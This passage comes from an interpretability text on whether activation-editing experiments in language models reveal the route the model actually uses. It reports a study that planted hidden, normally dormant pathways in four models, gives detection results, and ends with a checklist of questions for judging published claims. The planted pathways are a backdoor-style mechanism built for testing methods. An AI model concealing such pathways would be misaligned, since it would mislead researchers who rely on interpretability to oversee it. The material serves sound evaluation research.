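Even if an edit produces every word in the table, it may do so through a computation that the model never uses on ordinary text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This is often harmless, but it can switch on parts of the network that are normally inactive, and these can produce the answer that the researcher predicted. It can also cause changes that don't show up on the test prompts.

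Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how easily researchers could detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the input to one of the layers, u is a fixed direction, and b is larger than u · x on every prompt in the benchmark. The unit therefore outputs zero unless an edit pushes x beyond its usual range. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which successful edits depended on them.

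Distance from the nearest natural vector was a poor way to detect wrong-route successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she". Treating more distant edited vectors as more suspicious did worse than chance, with an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46. A better method forces the later units back into the range they have in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. Its AUROC was 0.82 or higher when some units had left their normal range, but between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. Versions that also compare combinations of units did better in the second case, though not reliably.

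Fitted subspaces were especially prone to the problem. Liu and Chen trained *distributed alignment search*, the method Steele and colleagues used to find their subspaces, on models with planted pathways. When those pathways involved out-of-range units, 81 to 100 per cent of the method's successes on the pronoun task came mostly through the planted pathways. The search optimises for the wanted answer, whether or not the model reaches it by the natural route.

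In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits relied on units outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of successful edits on subject-verb agreement did, but only when Liu and Chen excluded the subspace containing the genuine signal from their search. Neither figure includes unnatural combinations of normal values, which their check can miss.

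For the box test, it makes sense to swap whole vectors first and fit a subspace only after those swaps work. The researcher should compare the fitted subspace with a random one of the same size, then remove the fitted one from an unedited run. If the model still answers correctly, copying the subspace may have worked through a route the model doesn't normally need.

### Questions for a published claim

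A reader can ask the following of any paper that reports a world state, a belief or a truth direction in a language model.

- Whose view of which fact does the claim concern, and in what kind of text?
- Does some speaker in the texts disagree with the facts, and do the fact and each belief have different words?
- Could the model answer for every speaker, in every order, before the edit?
- Which answers did the researchers expect to stay the same, and did they write this down before they ran the test?
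- At which tokens and layers did they intervene, and could the edit simply have inserted the finished answer?
- How large was the biggest unwanted change, in log-odds as well as in probability?
- Did the edit change a consequence that the text never stated?
- What did it do to details that the text leaves open?
- Did it work in a role, a frame and a set of sentences that the researchers had not used to find it?
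- Does the model need the edited activations when nobody is editing them?
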